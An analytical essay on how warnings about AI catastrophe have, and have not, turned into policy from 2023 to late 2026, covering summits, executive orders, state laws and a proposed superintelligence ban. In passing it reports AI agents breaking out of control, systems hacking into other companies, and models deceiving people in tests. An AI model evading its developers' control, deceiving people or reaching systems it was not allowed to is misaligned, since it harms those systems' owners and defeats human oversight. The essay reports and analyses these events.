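Warnings about AI have repeatedly led to hearings, speeches and summits within months. Laws have taken longer. California and New York adopted theirs in late 2025, by which time politicians in Washington had largely stopped talking about catastrophe. A proposal can also come before the alarm that seems to have prompted it. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction a major news story.

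### Policy windows and fading attention

In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about why some subjects in health and transport suddenly got the government's attention while others waited for years. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when three things coincide: officials recognise a problem, often because of a disaster; specialists have a workable proposal ready; and the politics are favourable, for instance after an election. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so people with a favourite proposal wait for a problem to attach it to. Someone who has wanted licences for AI since 2015 might present them as the answer to deepfakes one year and to escaped AI agents the next.

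The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people assume the country can solve the problem if it tries. Their enthusiasm fades when they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Eventually they get discouraged or bored, and another problem replaces it in the news. But the agencies governments set up during the period of enthusiasm often survive, so officials go on dealing with the problem after the public has lost interest.

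Kingdon's account is much easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because by then anyone can say that a policy window was open. It helps to distinguish between the ways governments respond. Hearings and speeches show only that an issue has their attention, a bill is still a proposal, and even an enacted rule may change little until officials enforce it.

### From an open letter to Bletchley Park

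The Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause on 22 March 2023. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. On 16 May Sam Altman testified to the Senate, where the discussion moved from extinction to jobs within minutes. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear.

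In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out six days later, so it can't have prompted the government's initial attention, but the open letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google may have contributed.

Officials later quoted the statement on extinction risk, including Ursula von der Leyen in her speech to the European Parliament on 13 September, which Bareis and colleagues cite. Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October. By then, Price notes, existential risk had also come up in the White House and Downing Street. Quotation is better evidence of influence than timing, which could be coincidental, but a politician can quote a sentence without committing to anything.

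President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and to share the results of their safety tests. The order doesn't mention extinction, but its definition of a dangerous model includes models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. By January 2024, about ten months after the open letter, concern about loss of control had become a rule that officials enforced. The White House announced that month that it had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel developers to report.

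Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found "plenty more to worry about". This is as weak a piece of evidence as the story of Reagan and *The Day After*. Biden's staff had been working on AI before the film came out.

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models. These institutes were the summit's more durable result. In Downs's account, such bodies remain after the enthusiasm has gone.

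The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so talk of extinction can't explain why the EU wanted a law. The proposal had no special category for the largest general-purpose models, but the final text adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An explanatory passage lists possible dangers, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The passage attributes the list to international approaches, and its wording on self-copying matches a voluntary code that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, a few weeks before the EU's negotiators reached their deal. The passage is probably the clearest trace of the 2023 debate in a major law.

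Companies were influencing the same text. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In November France and Germany, each with a promising AI company to protect, argued for self-regulation of the largest models. They got weaker duties than the Parliament had wanted, but not self-regulation. Bareis and colleagues add that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the warnings, later chaired one of the working groups that wrote the detailed code for these models.

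### The retreat of 2025

In July 2024 the Republican Party's election platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for a summit. The French hosts dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement, though it was mild and said little about catastrophe. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same week. India called the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

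The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, made more than 90 recommendations. Most were about removing rules, building data centres faster and exporting American technology, but it also recommended research on how to control AI systems and government tests of whether the most advanced models could help someone make weapons. The British institute, under its new name, also kept testing models. Some of the work that began in 2023 continued, but officials now justified it on national security grounds.

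Companies lobbied hard for this turn. In its March 2025 submission on the plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI developers from state laws and argued that state rules could help China catch up. The company's reported spending on federal lobbying had risen from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, which is close to what OpenAI wanted. But Republicans had promised to deregulate AI eight months before OpenAI's submission, so the lobbying probably affected the details of the policy more than its direction.

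Industry lobbying does not always succeed. Several large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The House of Representatives approved the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The ban's opponents included state attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. Most of them said little about superintelligence, but they helped preserve states' ability to regulate catastrophic risk. This gives some support to campaigners who want to start with everyday harms.

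Downs's cycle fits the behaviour of officials in 2025 better than that of the public. Speeches about extinction became rare, but polls showed no comparable fall in public worry, and few voters had ranked AI highly to begin with. A more obvious cause of the officials' retreat was an election that was mostly about other subjects. This supports Kingdon, who expected a change of government to close some policy windows and open others.

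Bareis and colleagues, by contrast, call the alliance between Elon Musk and Trump perhaps the most striking case of existential-risk thinking meeting political power. They also think Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vance helped bring that agenda to the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to reconcile with what Vance said in Paris or with the Action Plan. Musk had warned about AI for a decade and was one of Trump's closest advisers in early 2025, yet the administration repealed the main federal rule on the subject.

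### What the states enacted

California had tried first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some disasters. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill. They consider its wording alarmist, and quote its concern with AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, saying that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The companies that opposed the bill had given a different reason. Newsom accepted that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and asked a group of experts to suggest something better.

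Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to at least a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The routes it lists include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The law therefore treats loss of control as a real possibility, but its threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction.

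The main difference from SB 1047 is that developers must disclose what they do about the risk but are not liable for a disaster merely because it happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would be less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Legislators had passed a version in June with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before she signed, Hochul insisted on changes that cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Industry had lobbied against the bill. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment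 firm Andreessen Horowitz support, then made the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target in a congressional race. Anthropic took the opposite side and gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it is unclear whether either will be enforced. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without the protections that its own safety plan required. OpenAI disputed this. Such a complaint can embarrass a company, but only the state's attorney general can ask a court to fine it.

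A federal law could still override both. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue, although the new Congress might set a federal standard.

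Other countries have mostly combined broad laws with light enforcement. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. China's non-binding 2025 AI safety framework listed loss of control among the dangers.

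### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Other senators proposed rules about superintelligence before Sanders did. On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines "artificial superintelligence" and counts a loss-of-control scenario as an "adverse AI incident" even if nothing worse follows. Developers would have to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the minimum fine at $1 million for each day of a violation. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, where only one of the 28 members had sponsored it.

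Sanders had wanted a pause since at least March 2026. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, presented this as a pause for "the safety of humanity". The bill's findings, summarised in *Section by Section* (2026), quote Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Amodei doubting that humanity is ready for such power. The moratorium bill went to the same committee as Hawley's (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

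Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

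Read literally, the first definition might have banned products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that Brockman said it could be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a later text in which a system must beat people in most domains to meet the first definition. The other definition now covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

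The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU uses the same threshold, and California's is ten times as high. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover even new models trained with about half as much computation as that 2023 model. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The Senate could therefore prolong it, deliberately or not, by being slow to confirm the department's leaders.

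Afterwards, a developer would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify themselves. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so regulators would have to decide how much deception to allow. That decision could affect companies more than the ban on superintelligence.

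People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, calls the prison term similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because since 2004 American law has set a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority, while 20 years is the maximum for helping certain foreign weapons programmes. The proposed term is lighter than the penalty for making a nuclear weapon, but it would still be an unusually long sentence for writing software.

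The bill would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls and other means to prevent anyone from building it abroad. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, think a compulsory American pause should wait for such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled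 to agree on much weaker rules.

### Trump, the chief executives and the UN

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the people who now say "AI is going to kill us all" had once predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, traces this to a 2018 UN report which said that the world was about 12 years from passing a warming limit. The report did not say that everyone would die. Even if the comparison had been accurate, a false prediction about the climate would be little evidence about AI. Trump also rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology, and in his view the country that wins it simply wins. He announced that he would call it superintelligence because "artificial" made it sound fake.

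Less than an hour earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for "responsible pacing" and said killer robots must have no place in the future. In a brief it had just published on the Hugging Face incident, a UN scientific panel described a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a non-issue. He thought the useful debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

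The next day Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Amodei asked governments to prevent the use of AI to build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and agree on common testing standards. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked for licences for the most advanced systems.

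ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports how governments replied. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI safety at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. France, which had called the meeting, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. China's ambassador spoke mainly about each country's freedom to choose its technology and warned against rival blocs. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global institutions. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so its opposition alone could block one.

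At home, the executives' support for a slowdown also created a legal problem. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that public statements in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Competition law normally protects customers from firms that agree to hold back their products, with no general exception for products the firms consider an existential risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that such work need not wait for one. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint limits.

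On 30 November, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after they have shown adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to measure this by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also feared that companies would put more effort into training methods that the score doesn't capture. A shared measure would make a limit easier to check, but only if it tracked the dangerous abilities. This is a proposal from companies, and no government has adopted it.

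### Whether the warnings caused the policies

The main measures since 2023 have reached very different stages.

| Measure | Stage reached | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Enforced from early 2024 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU rules for the largest models | Enacted | In force since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Passed by the legislature | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
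| California's SB 53 | Enacted | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposal | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Data center moratorium | Proposal | Sent to a Senate committee in March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | Unveiled in September 2026 |

Coxon's resignation can't have caused the Sanders-Casar bill. Sanders's office described the ban, the pause, the new agency and the prison terms on 3 September, before the resignation, and all four were in the text he released after it. The definitions changed between the two versions, but a drafter could have made those changes without hearing of Coxon. The resignation may have brought the bill more publicity and perhaps some of its endorsements from employees of AI companies.

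The bill's sponsors gave their reasons on 3 September, and most concerned AI incidents. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than 1,000 agents and took OpenAI nearly two weeks to discover. It added that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their systems had hacked into other companies. Common Dreams likewise presented the bill as a response to such "breakout" events. The timing fits this explanation, since the incidents became public between July and early September, though politicians don't always give their real reasons.

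Incidents are only part of the explanation, however, because Sanders had asked for a pause in March, before any of them. His March bill quoted Musk and Amodei by name. The September announcement also relied on the companies' statements, including promises by Meta and OpenAI in 2025 to stop development if they could not make it safe. Insiders' warnings had thus provided material for two bills, but these were older warnings that did not need a viral post to reach Sanders. This looks much like Kingdon's account, in which an advocate already has a remedy and attaches it to the latest problem.

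Warnings may have had more effect on an existing law. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post and six days after Amodei's essay, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. An official can do this much faster than a legislature can write a new law. But ABC News places the order among proposals from possible 2028 presidential candidates, such as Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who announced his own plan four days later. Newsom could have been responding to the warnings, the incidents, his rivals or all three.

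Elections affect who finds a warning useful. Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, though some were meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the ambitious bills was likely to pass before the midterms. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September that the only plausible action was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI. Three weeks after insiders had warned that everyone might die, legislators were closest to acting on a complaint about costs that voters could see on their electricity bills.

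The state laws are the hardest to explain if attention leads directly to policy. California and New York acted more than two years after the open letter, when the federal government was hostile and the news was mostly about other things. The first wave of attention still mattered, since campaigners and legislators who became involved in 2023 wrote SB 1047, and SB 53 grew out of its defeat. The idea survived the quiet period because a small group of people had a draft, a governor had promised to try again, and a Senate vote left the states free to act. Lobbying helps explain why the resulting laws require disclosure and carry small fines, although Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were not simply the industry's.

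The Sanders-Casar bill's sponsors will need similar persistence. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so they will have to introduce theirs again.
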